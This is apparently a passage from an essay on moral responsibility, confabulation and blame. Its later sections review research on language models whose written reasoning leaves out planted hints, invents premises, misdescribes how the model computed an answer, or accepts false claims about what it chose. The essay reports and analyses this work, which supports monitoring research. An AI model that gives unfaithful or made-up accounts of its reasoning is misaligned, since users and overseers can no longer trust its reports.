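Vargas also doubts whether rationalizations express values at all. When someone at dinner accuses Leo of rudeness and he says "I was only being honest", he may be using a stock excuse once to get through an awkward moment. Values should be fairly stable across situations, but an excuse may depend more on the situation than on the person. Vargas compares inferring values from such excuses to inferring character traits from behaviour, which Doris himself criticised in an earlier book, *Lack of Character* (2002). Doris can answer that a long series of excuses is better evidence than one, especially if Leo lives up to them even when doing so is to his disadvantage. But if he makes the same excuse every time and never acts on it, we learn only that the excuse is effective.

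### Values that other people supply

Conversation might also give people values that are not really theirs. Vargas finds hints in Doris's book that other people partly construct a person's values. He objects that this would remove much of the reason for basing agency on values. Values were supposed to distinguish what a person does from what her circumstances do to her, and they can't do so if her circumstances also determine what she values.

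In *The participatory dimension of individual responsibility*, Bonicalzi and Gallotti (2018) take a more favourable view of this influence. They propose that talking things over aligns people with one another and gives them new ways to share values and standards of reasoning, and so to exercise responsible agency.

Alignment can also be less benign. Imagine that Leo and Anna's parents mocked every ambition their children mentioned and called the mockery frankness. After years of this, Anna gives up writing and says that she values modesty. She plans her life around modesty and cites it when friends ask about her novel, so she meets Doris's definition, even though her family may simply have worn her down.

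Doris could reply that we all get our values from other people, and that Anna presumably learned to love novels from someone too. That is true, but nobody punished her for disliking a book. If the family withdrew their affection whenever she defended her ambition, her agreement is poor evidence that modesty is her own value. It would be better evidence if she had been able to argue back, and if she would still value modesty after understanding how she came to. Doris's theory needs some condition of this kind, because otherwise a bully who talks his victim into defending her own submission would count as helping her to become an agent.

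### Blaming someone for a single remark

Doris asked how a reflectivist could ever rule out defeaters behind a particular action, but the same question arises for his own theory. Even if Leo has a long record of cruelty to Anna, tiredness or wine might have produced tonight's remark.

A pattern of behavior can help show whether someone's attitude led to a particular act. Suppose Leo belittles Anna at nine family dinners out of ten, and a brother who wished her well would do so at one in ten, because he was tired or drunk. If tiredness and drink affect Leo as much as they would anyone else, he would have made about one of his nine remarks even if he wished her well. The chance that any given remark depended on his attitude to her is therefore about eight in nine. That is surely enough to justify Anna in telling Leo off, though a court could not imprison him on such odds.

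But she has this evidence only because she has known him all her life. People often blame strangers for single acts, and if a stranger at the next table had made the same remark, she would have no pattern to go on. Doris's theory would then leave her about as uncertain as reflectivism does.

If accuracy isn't required, Anna has less to establish. As Vargas notes, the presence of a defeater then no longer matters by itself. She needs good reason to think that one of Leo's values was among the causes of the remark, even if wine was another. But Vargas suggests a similar standard for reflectivists, on which people are responsible if they responded to some sufficient reason. Doris's reflectivist opponents can rely on that standard if he can.

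### Conversation or responsiveness to reasons

Vargas values conversation mainly as a way of finding reasons. He contrasts Duke, the loner who already grasps them all, with a charming, talkative man who is very bad at recognising moral considerations. We might invite the second man to a party but could not count on him when something serious was at stake.

Leo could be that second man. He talks readily about why he does things, and his friends accept his explanations, but none of this makes him notice that his sister is miserable. So conversation is not enough for good moral agency. Duke's case suggests that it isn't necessary either, but only because Doris stipulates that Duke already has all the reasons he needs. Real people often learn that they have hurt someone by being told, and without such conversations they would miss many of the reasons that Duke grasps alone.

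The example of Duke also weakens Doris's view less than Vargas implies. Doris never claimed that conversation was the only route to responsible agency, and the example doesn't show that Duke could do without values. Someone who recognised every reason for kindness but cared about none of them would not be acting well. At most, the example shows that conversation matters because of what it enables people to notice and do.

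### Whether blame requires awareness

Other philosophers ask what Leo had to be aware of. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains that to be responsible for a bad action, people must be aware of at least some of what makes it bad. Levy does not require them to know every mental state that influenced them, since then nobody would ever be responsible for anything. He counts someone as aware of a fact if it is guiding her thought or behaviour and ordinary cues would bring it easily to mind.

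Levy bases this requirement on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain broadcasts conscious information to many of its systems at once. A person can then compare the information with her other beliefs, values and goals, and change course if it conflicts with them. Information she is unaware of reaches fewer systems, so it can guide her only in a narrow and inflexible way. Levy concludes that a person's actions fully express who she is, and are properly under her control, only when she knows what is good or bad about them.

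His clearest example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 got up in his sleep, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house, strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. The jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Parks could follow the road, but he was not aware that he was attacking people he was fond of, so nothing he valued could stop him.

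Levy applies the same reasoning to people in an experiment who chose a male police chief and adjusted the criteria to suit him. The experiment has not replicated, but his argument needs only one such person. He says that her decision was sexist but that she is not directly to blame for it. She could compare only the confabulated criterion, such as the need for a degree, with her values, and that criterion was respectable. If she would have changed her mind on realising that the man's sex had influenced her, then she never made the comparison that would have exposed her sexism.

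Levy judges people in a hurry differently. In an experiment with trainee priests at Princeton, 63% of those with plenty of time stopped for a man slumped in a doorway, but only 10% of those running late did. The trainees may not have realised how much hurrying affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. Levy thinks this is enough to make them responsible.

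Like the trainees, Leo knows what he is doing, which is humiliating Anna in front of her friends. Like the person choosing a police chief, he has a respectable explanation that hides his motive from him. So Levy can blame him for knowingly humiliating her, but probably not for doing it out of cruelty. This seems roughly right about the humiliation but less satisfying about the cruelty, which Anna will mind most.

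A small change in the story would also change Levy's verdict. If Leo had been so taken up with his own frankness that he never noticed Anna's face, and sincerely expected her to be grateful, Levy would have to excuse him or find some earlier fault, such as refusing to listen when she once told him how such remarks made her feel. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, give two reasons to doubt this way of tracing blame. First, Leo may not have understood what he was doing on the earlier occasion either, in which case we must look even further back. Second, the earlier fault is often less serious than the later one. They cite George Sher's example of forgetting a dog in a hot car, which is much worse than deciding to bring it along.

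### Blame without awareness

King and Carruthers think that awareness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. People often have "blindspots" about their own motives, and others recognise the true motive and hold them responsible for acting on it. An unconscious motive can even make a person more blameworthy, since a spontaneous remark sometimes reveals more about someone than a considered one.

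The condition they reject is stricter than Levy's because it requires the main psychological causes of an action to be conscious. Leo's blindness to his cruelty is a good counterexample to it, but a weaker one to Levy's condition, which Leo may meet just by knowing that he is hurting Anna.

They also explain Parks's acquittal differently. The brain regions involved in decision-making and evaluation are largely inactive during sleepwalking, so Parks's attack reflected nothing he believed or valued. On this view, that is why he has an excuse, and his lack of awareness was just a symptom of the same inactivity. Leo was awake, and his remark did reflect his attitude to Anna.

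But unconscious processes in people who are awake may still involve their values. King and Carruthers discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends, then puts on the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy thinks the information was not available to her in the way that responsibility requires. King and Carruthers suggest that her brain registered the date but did not treat it as important enough to deserve her attention. The system that directs attention compares whatever might deserve it with a person's goals and values, which is why people at a noisy party notice their own name in someone else's conversation. She would probably have remembered the anniversary if she had cared more about it.

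This could explain how Leo might overlook his sister's face. But attention also depends on habit, tiredness and whatever else is going on. King and Carruthers apply their account even to parents who forget a child in a hot car, and accept the unsettling implication that some of them may have lacked proper concern for the child at that moment. It seems more natural to say that these parents cared a great deal and their attention lapsed. King and Carruthers admit that we rarely know which thoughts were active in such cases, so we usually can't tell whether a lapse reflects what someone values.

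Angela Smith and George Sher defend responsibility without awareness on somewhat different grounds. Smith thinks that what people notice and forget usually reflects what they judge to be important, so others can reasonably ask them to answer for it. If Leo didn't notice that Anna was close to tears, others can hold that against him. Sher asks whether the person had evidence that he was doing wrong, whether missing it fell below a standard that applies to him, and whether the features that make him the person he is explain why he missed it. The lapse need not express a bad attitude, so even a devoted owner who forgets her dog can be to blame. Leo can be to blame too. He is never this frank with his boss, which gives him plenty of evidence about his motives, and his lifelong rivalry with Anna explains why he has overlooked it.

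King and Carruthers (2012), in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness*, give a more general reason not to require awareness. Carruthers thinks that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, and that there may be no conscious attitudes. King and Carruthers argue that a theory of responsibility should assume as little as possible about how the mind works, so it should not depend on conscious attitudes existing. In his reply, *A role for consciousness after all* (2012), Levy says that how people become aware of their attitudes makes no difference. Once they are aware, they behave differently, and that matters to whether we should excuse them. This is a good answer, because if Anna's friends persuade Leo that he is being cruel, he can start to restrain himself, even if he knows about his cruelty only in the way that they do.

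### A fair opportunity to do better

Leo's ability to restrain himself is central to David Brink and Dana Nelkin's account, which Doris concedes he should have considered. They hold that someone is blameworthy only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This requires that he was able to recognise the reasons against what he did and to act on them, and that his situation gave him a reasonable chance to use those abilities. He would not have had that chance if, for example, someone had threatened him.

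On this account, the appalled Leo is to blame. He knows that humiliating people is wrong, he could see its effect on Anna, and nothing forced him to speak. Knowing his motive might have helped him to stop, but he had enough reason to stop without knowing it. His blame doesn't depend on whether he would defend his pleasure in deflating her, so the account avoids the awkward result of Doris's theory.

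It also explains why some defeaters excuse and others do not. A voter who has never heard of ballot order effects has little chance to correct for them. The person choosing a police chief is in between, because she may not have been aware of her bias but could have written down the criteria in advance. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of Levy's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the related suggestion that people who base responsibility on control could appeal to the *potential* for someone to become aware of an unconscious attitude.

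That potential has to be realistic. Almost anyone could discover almost anything about himself with enough therapy and candid friends, and it would be unfair to blame people for every motive they might have uncovered. Brink and Nelkin do not say exactly how much opportunity is fair, so people will still disagree about hard cases. But their account focuses the disagreement on useful questions, such as what others had told Leo about his behaviour and how difficult it would have been for him to keep quiet.

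### Blame for the remark and blame for the explanation

Leo told Anna that her novel was hopeless, and afterwards he told everyone that he had said so out of honesty. The explanation did some harm of its own, because it made Anna look as if she couldn't take the truth and gave Leo a reason not to apologise.

He believes his explanation, so he is not lying, and if he is to blame for it, it is for carelessness. How careless he was depends on his evidence. The first time, he may have had no reason to suspect himself, in which case his explanation was an innocent mistake. That would not excuse the remark, since he knew it would hurt. By the tenth dinner, Anna and his wife may both have told him that he is only this honest when there is an audience. If he repeats the explanation without considering what they said, he is to blame for the explanation as well as the remark.

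People can also be to blame for their explanation alone. Suppose Levy is right that the person who hired the male police chief was not directly to blame for her choice. A colleague then shows her that she preferred the man in each of her last ten appointments, and that her criteria fitted the man every time. If she repeats that the job needed someone with a degree, she is ignoring evidence she is fully aware of, so even Levy could blame her for that explanation.

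Many false explanations deserve no blame. The split-brain patient had no way of knowing about the snow scene. The diner who credits her generous tip to quick service harms nobody, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to consider whether the weather influenced her.

If Leo eventually admits that he enjoys hurting Anna, his explanation will be accurate, but that won't make what he said at dinner any less cruel. If he hurts her again, he will be more to blame, because he will know why he is doing it.

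## Language models whose stated reasons omit what changed their answers

Anna can't find out whether Leo would have made his remark without an audience, because nobody can rerun the dinner. Researchers can run this kind of test on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They ask it a question twice, changing one detail the second time, and compare the answers. When the answer changes, the reasons the model writes often don't mention that detail.

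### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of one. It uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. In 2022 researchers found that models solved simple logic and maths problems better if the prompt included worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, developers have since trained "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write such text without special prompting.

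A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model calculates the answer partly from the reasoning it has just written. If a user asks for an explanation afterwards, it comes too late to affect the answer. The split-brain patient P.S. was also explaining after the fact when he said why his hand was on the shovel. A chain of thought is more like the deliberation that interests Korsgaard and Moran.

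A language model calculates its answer from everything in the prompt as well as from its written reasoning, or chain of thought. A hint in the prompt can therefore change the answer by changing the reasoning, or it can change the answer directly, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what caused the answer.

### Planting a hint

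Miles Turpin and others introduced the basic test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Young's own version of the test works like this:

1. The model answers a question with four options. Suppose it chooses B.
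2. Young asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, Young counts the hint as having changed the answer. Otherwise he leaves the case out.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it relies on the hint to reach D.

The faithfulness rate is the share of *changed* answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

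Unlike the ballot lotteries, this test can link an arbitrary influence to a particular choice. The link is not quite certain, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Small differences in wording can change a model's answer for no obvious reason, so some of the switches to D may have had nothing to do with the professor, in which case reasoning that left him out was accurate.

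In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports their results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

| Study | Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and others | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
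| Chen and others | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 75% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 40% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears three times, with rates from 39% to 75%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Chen's, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The judging method clearly matters a lot, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% when Young scored the same transcripts another way. That method accepted any chain of thought containing telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of three models. It also raised the average for the professor hint across all 12 models from 54% to 97%. Presumably many chains of thought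 mentioned the professor and then presented D as a conclusion they had reached independently.

These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of the models. Comparisons within one study are more informative, and they suggest that training matters more than size. Two models in Young's study each had 32 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), but one scored 56% and the other 81%.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young's main judge found that models acknowledged the hint in 36% of cases when the prompt claimed that the model had given the answer in an earlier conversation, but in 79% when the hint came from an answer key accessed without permission. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most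 people in Maier's two-cord experiment didn't credit a helpful hint either.

Young also found a gap between the chain of thought and the final response that a user reads. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress information that appears in their reasoning. But many responses may omit the hint simply because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which a short response can do without mentioning it.

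### Contradictions without a hint

Users seldom plant misleading hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They asked each question in both directions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. One answer should be yes and the other no.

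Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. Its reasoning correctly placed the river in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat in Argentina. But it also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, leaned towards yes or no on questions of that type, and made errors that fit that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small amount of it.

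Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge hints 75% of the time in Chen's test but was unfaithful on only 0.04% of pairs in Arcuschin and colleagues' test. These rates are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority in which no bias had a visible effect. In Young's results, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of the answers that a written hint had changed (3,115 of 10,276), but those cases were only about 10% of all 29,880 questions asked with such a hint.

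The two kinds of rate would measure different things even if they had the same denominator. Researchers chose the planted hints because they were strong influences, likely to change the model's answers. The reversed questions detect only influences that make a model contradict itself consistently, so they would miss a bias that affected its reasoning without producing a contradiction.

The contradictions might also arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model retrieves, in which case the stated reasoning may still reflect how the model reached its answer. For a typical model, the reasoning in about half of the unfaithful pairs gave inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but kept the same line of argument. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which different retrieval can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that one model's internal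 activity before it began reasoning predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly it favoured yes across types of question.

The lowest rates need some caution because about 2% of the pairs in a sample still seemed ambiguous when one of the researchers checked them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 0.04% of pairs wrong, so a few ambiguous questions could account for its whole score.

Ballot order is a better analogy for a tendency to answer yes than for the influence of the professor's opinion. A student could say without embarrassment that they deferred to a Stanford professor, but nobody would defend an answer by saying that they tend to answer yes to questions about rivers.

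### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether they could predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning. A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the chain of thought, in five small models answering two-choice questions. They averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and, separately, those that preceded "no" answers. To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how far its activations lay along the direction from the "no" average to the "yes" average.

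Given one question that the model went on to answer yes and one that it went on to answer no, guessing which was which would be right half the time. Predictions from the model's activations were right at least 98% of the time for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 81% to 96% of the time for questions about sport, and only 69% to 88% of the time for logical deduction.

Predicting a model's answer doesn't show that the answer is already settled. Someone who knows which party I support can often predict my vote before I have read the leaflets, but the leaflets may still change my mind. Cox and colleagues think the activations probably represent general ideas, such as implausibility, rather than a particular answer.

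Cox and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by adding numbers to its activations that pushed them towards the opposite answer. This reversed more than half of the answers in many tests. It worked better than random pushes of the same size, though strong random pushes also reversed many answers. These results suggest that the activations help cause the answer. They are weaker evidence that the activations fix the answer *before* the reasoning, because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote both the reasoning and the answer.

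Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the activations of two much larger reasoning models as the models wrote. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could predict the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it, and they call the rest of the reasoning "performative". On hard science questions, they found what they regard as genuine reasoning. The text changed course, for example by going back over an earlier step, almost only in responses where the predicted answer also shifted sharply.

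An attempt to repeat the result for easy questions failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a quarter of the way through the reasoning, the final answer could be predicted from the model's activations 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. By the end, this rose to 91.5%. But the test used a single model with 7 billion parameters and a simpler way of reading the activations, and one of its planned checks failed. More replications are needed, since this one is not strong evidence against Boppana and colleagues.

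### Whether the written steps matter

In Cox's experiments, the activations predicted answers least well on logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped most. One model got 65% of those problems right without a chain of thought and 90% with one. If a model needs the steps to reach an answer, they can't just be a justification for an answer it already had.

This also explains an odd result from an older test. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic altered or removed chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed. An answer that stayed the same suggested that the reasoning had made no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that, by this measure, faithfulness increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The questions may have been easy enough for large models to answer without a chain of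 thought. As Cox and colleagues point out, a model that ignores a mistake inserted into its reasoning and still answers correctly has behaved well, even though the test counts it as unfaithful.

A model's written reasoning steps may help it for reasons other than their content. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought. In another experiment, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without making a model worse at a formal task. Kambhampati compares such text to mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objects that some of the best-known critical studies tested models that are now obsolete.

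The objection is hard for researchers outside the AI companies to assess. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Much of the 2026 research therefore uses downloadable models, which are often smaller and older, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Leaving a cause out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's calculations involve too many interacting parts for any readable text to list. They note that even Chen's group considers chains of thought useful for monitoring models, though it warns against relying on them alone.

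A hint can change a model's answer directly or through the reasoning the model writes, and the researchers' best evidence comes from measuring these effects separately. Suppose a model gives answer D a 10% chance when the prompt contains no hint. The researchers add a professor's opinion to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the chance rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. They then remove the opinion but insert the reasoning the model wrote when it was there, and the chance is 50%. The effect through the reasoning is therefore 40 points above the original 10%, even if that reasoning never mentions a professor.

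The numbers in this example are invented, but Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear effect through the reasoning in all three small models and on all three sets of questions they tested. The size of this effect relative to the direct effect varied. When the prompt instead gave the answer in a data tag, the direct effect was generally larger.

So a chain of thought that leaves out the hint can still help produce the answer, much as Frank's belief about Arno's typing contributed to his hiring decision. A reader may learn from the model's reasoning what led to D, but not why the reasoning moved towards D.

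Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often leave out the hint for lack of space. They had models answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one chain of thought would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% after 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its answers, independently each time, would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Chen's group also found that chains of thought that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, which is hard to explain by a shortage of space.

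The hint is more than a background cause. The model would not have chosen D without it, so any explanation of why it chose D rather than B has to mention the professor.

### Making a reason up

A model that omits a hint from its stated reasons has not necessarily fabricated them. If the hint points to the right answer, the model may leave it out and still give a sound argument. But in Young's test the hint always pointed to an option marked as wrong. Except on the few questions with faulty answer keys, any argument for that option that did not rely on the hint had to contain a mistake. The test does not record what kind of mistake it was, or whether the model gave an argument at all.

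When Cox and colleagues pushed models towards a wrong answer, some chains of thought stated false premises that supported it, while others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues call the false premises "confabulation", but these were about things like sport, not about why the model gave its answer.

Some chains of thought misdescribe the model's own work. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, was asked for which whole numbers *n* an equation has solutions. It tried a single case for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination, although the final answer was correct. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier research in which hints in questions changed reasoning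 models' answers, but the models denied seeing any hint.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for these omissions without planting hints, by changing parts of a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation correctly identifies which parts affect its answer. In one case, the chain of thought attributed the choice of a television programme to its popularity, which the researchers judged to be the wrong cause. In others, the reasoning left out so much that a reader could not have predicted what the model would do, although none of the causes it gave were wrong.

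It can be hard to tell whether a model's stated reasons omit a cause. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models documents that contradicted well-established facts, and compared cases in which the same model accepted a document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. One document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about him both times but reached opposite conclusions. Across 71 such pairs, the reasoning was almost as similar as in pairs whose answers agreed. However, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the reasoning, and only one set of instructions told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The removed phrases may have stated why the answers differed.

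Longer reasoning does not always stop a model from making up reasons. When Arcuschin and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet write much longer chains of thought, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. With the shorter limit, it declined to answer at least once on 27% of the questions, usually for lack of information. With the longer limit, this fell to 6.5%, and on some of these questions the model made up reasons to answer yes or no.

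## Language models' reports about themselves, and what they imply for agency

The hint experiments check whether a model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Researchers can also mislead a model about what it answered, much as the Lund group misled people about which photograph they had picked. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried this on both people and models.

### Swapped choices for people and for models

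Developers train language models partly on the preferences of annotators, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Wu gave this task to 50 people online. Each judged 20 pairs and explained some of the choices on a separate page. The page showed only the response they had picked, except four times per person, when it showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

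People did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an account of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a rival response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some of these participants probably noticed more than they said. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this was the wrong response. Two-fifths of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected to one described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many preferences may also have been weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% by chance.

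Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response from each pair and gave its reasons. Wu next congratulated the model on preferring the *other* response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 once called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then accepted that it had preferred that response and praised it as focused and clear.

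When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, six still detected nearly every false attribution, and one accepted it less often. The letter DeepSeek-R1 had chosen was still in the conversation, so the evidence against the attribution was available.

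Models may sometimes accept a false statement about their choice even though they detect the error. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. A model that gives way so easily to an opinion may also go along with a false statement about what it chose, much as some people keep quiet because they trust the experimenter.

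### Why rereading a transcript is not self-knowledge

To catch a false attribution, a model only needs to compare the user's claim with its own earlier reply, which is still in the conversation. Another model or a person could do this equally well from the same transcript, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test, catching the error is not evidence of introspection.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, builds this point into a definition. Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

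1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
3. The state influences the report inside the model, not through text that the model has already written.
4. The model registers the state in some way before describing it, instead of just blurting out whatever word the state makes likely.

Rereading fails the third condition for people as well as models. A woman who checks her diary to find out how she voted in 1997 learns something true about herself, but her biographer could learn it the same way. The diary may record only which candidate she chose. Any reasons it includes are only the ones she wrote down at the time, which may be as incomplete as a model's chain of thought.

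Showing a model its earlier choice in the transcript can also make it more likely to keep that choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again, sometimes after advice from a supposed second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced the first answer in the transcript, but only 13.1% when the answer was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed. Some of the changes under "xx" were random variation, which showing the answer evidently suppressed.

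### Explanations that follow the answer

In 2025 Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a model as it added numbers. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, but its circuits had computed the sum differently. Lindsey later cited the work as evidence that models can misdescribe their own calculations.

The model's training text presumably contains many accounts of how people add but none of how the model itself does. Its explanation may therefore have come from common knowledge, like the shoppers' remarks about the knit. The explanation was a good justification for the answer, since anyone who followed the school method would get the right sum, but it was a false account of how the model produced that answer.

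In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied how language models explain choices made by chance. He showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and write only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's internal state was also the same, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he asked each model which option it had chosen, it named one anyway, and the answers were spread across all ten.

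Shkolnikov also had the program draw an option at random, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and added the result to the conversation. The models' later answers matched the drawn option about 99% of the time. Their explanations followed it too, so a different draw would have led the same model to explain a different choice. In this respect the draw resembles the lottery for ballot order.

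These explanations are weaker evidence of confabulation than they may seem. Shkolnikov required them to begin "I chose index N because", which discourages a model from writing that it had no reason. He also scored only the option named in each explanation, not the reason given. In a control condition, he wrote both a secret choice and a reason for it into the prompt, and the models reported that reason correctly, but they were again rereading text.

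### Reporting trained preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models can sometimes report what guides their choices when there is no transcript to reread. Their team included Adam Morris, who had tested people's knowledge of their own trade-offs. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height.
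2. They gave each character a random weight from −100 to +100 for each respect, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.
3. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The training examples never mentioned the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models had learned.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each respect.

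The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested choices for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those that guided their choices.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's report, compared with the weights learned later | .10 | −.01 |
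| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |
| New characters, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after practice | .71 | .70 |

Common sense cannot explain the second row, because the weights were random and the original models guessed them barely better than chance. The models could not have inferred their preferences from their choices either, since they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. The last two rows are less clear. With the new characters, the models relied on ordinary assumptions about what such characters would want, so general knowledge could also help with the reports.

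Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose as if high ceilings were bad may also have made it more likely to write that high ceilings are bad, without any introspection. That would hardly matter for the accuracy requirement, which concerns only whether a report is right. The models' best figures are close to the .80 that Morris's group found in people. But the researchers gave the models, like the renters, a list of respectable considerations to report on, so the models could do well on this test and still miss a defeater.

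### Noticing an injected concept

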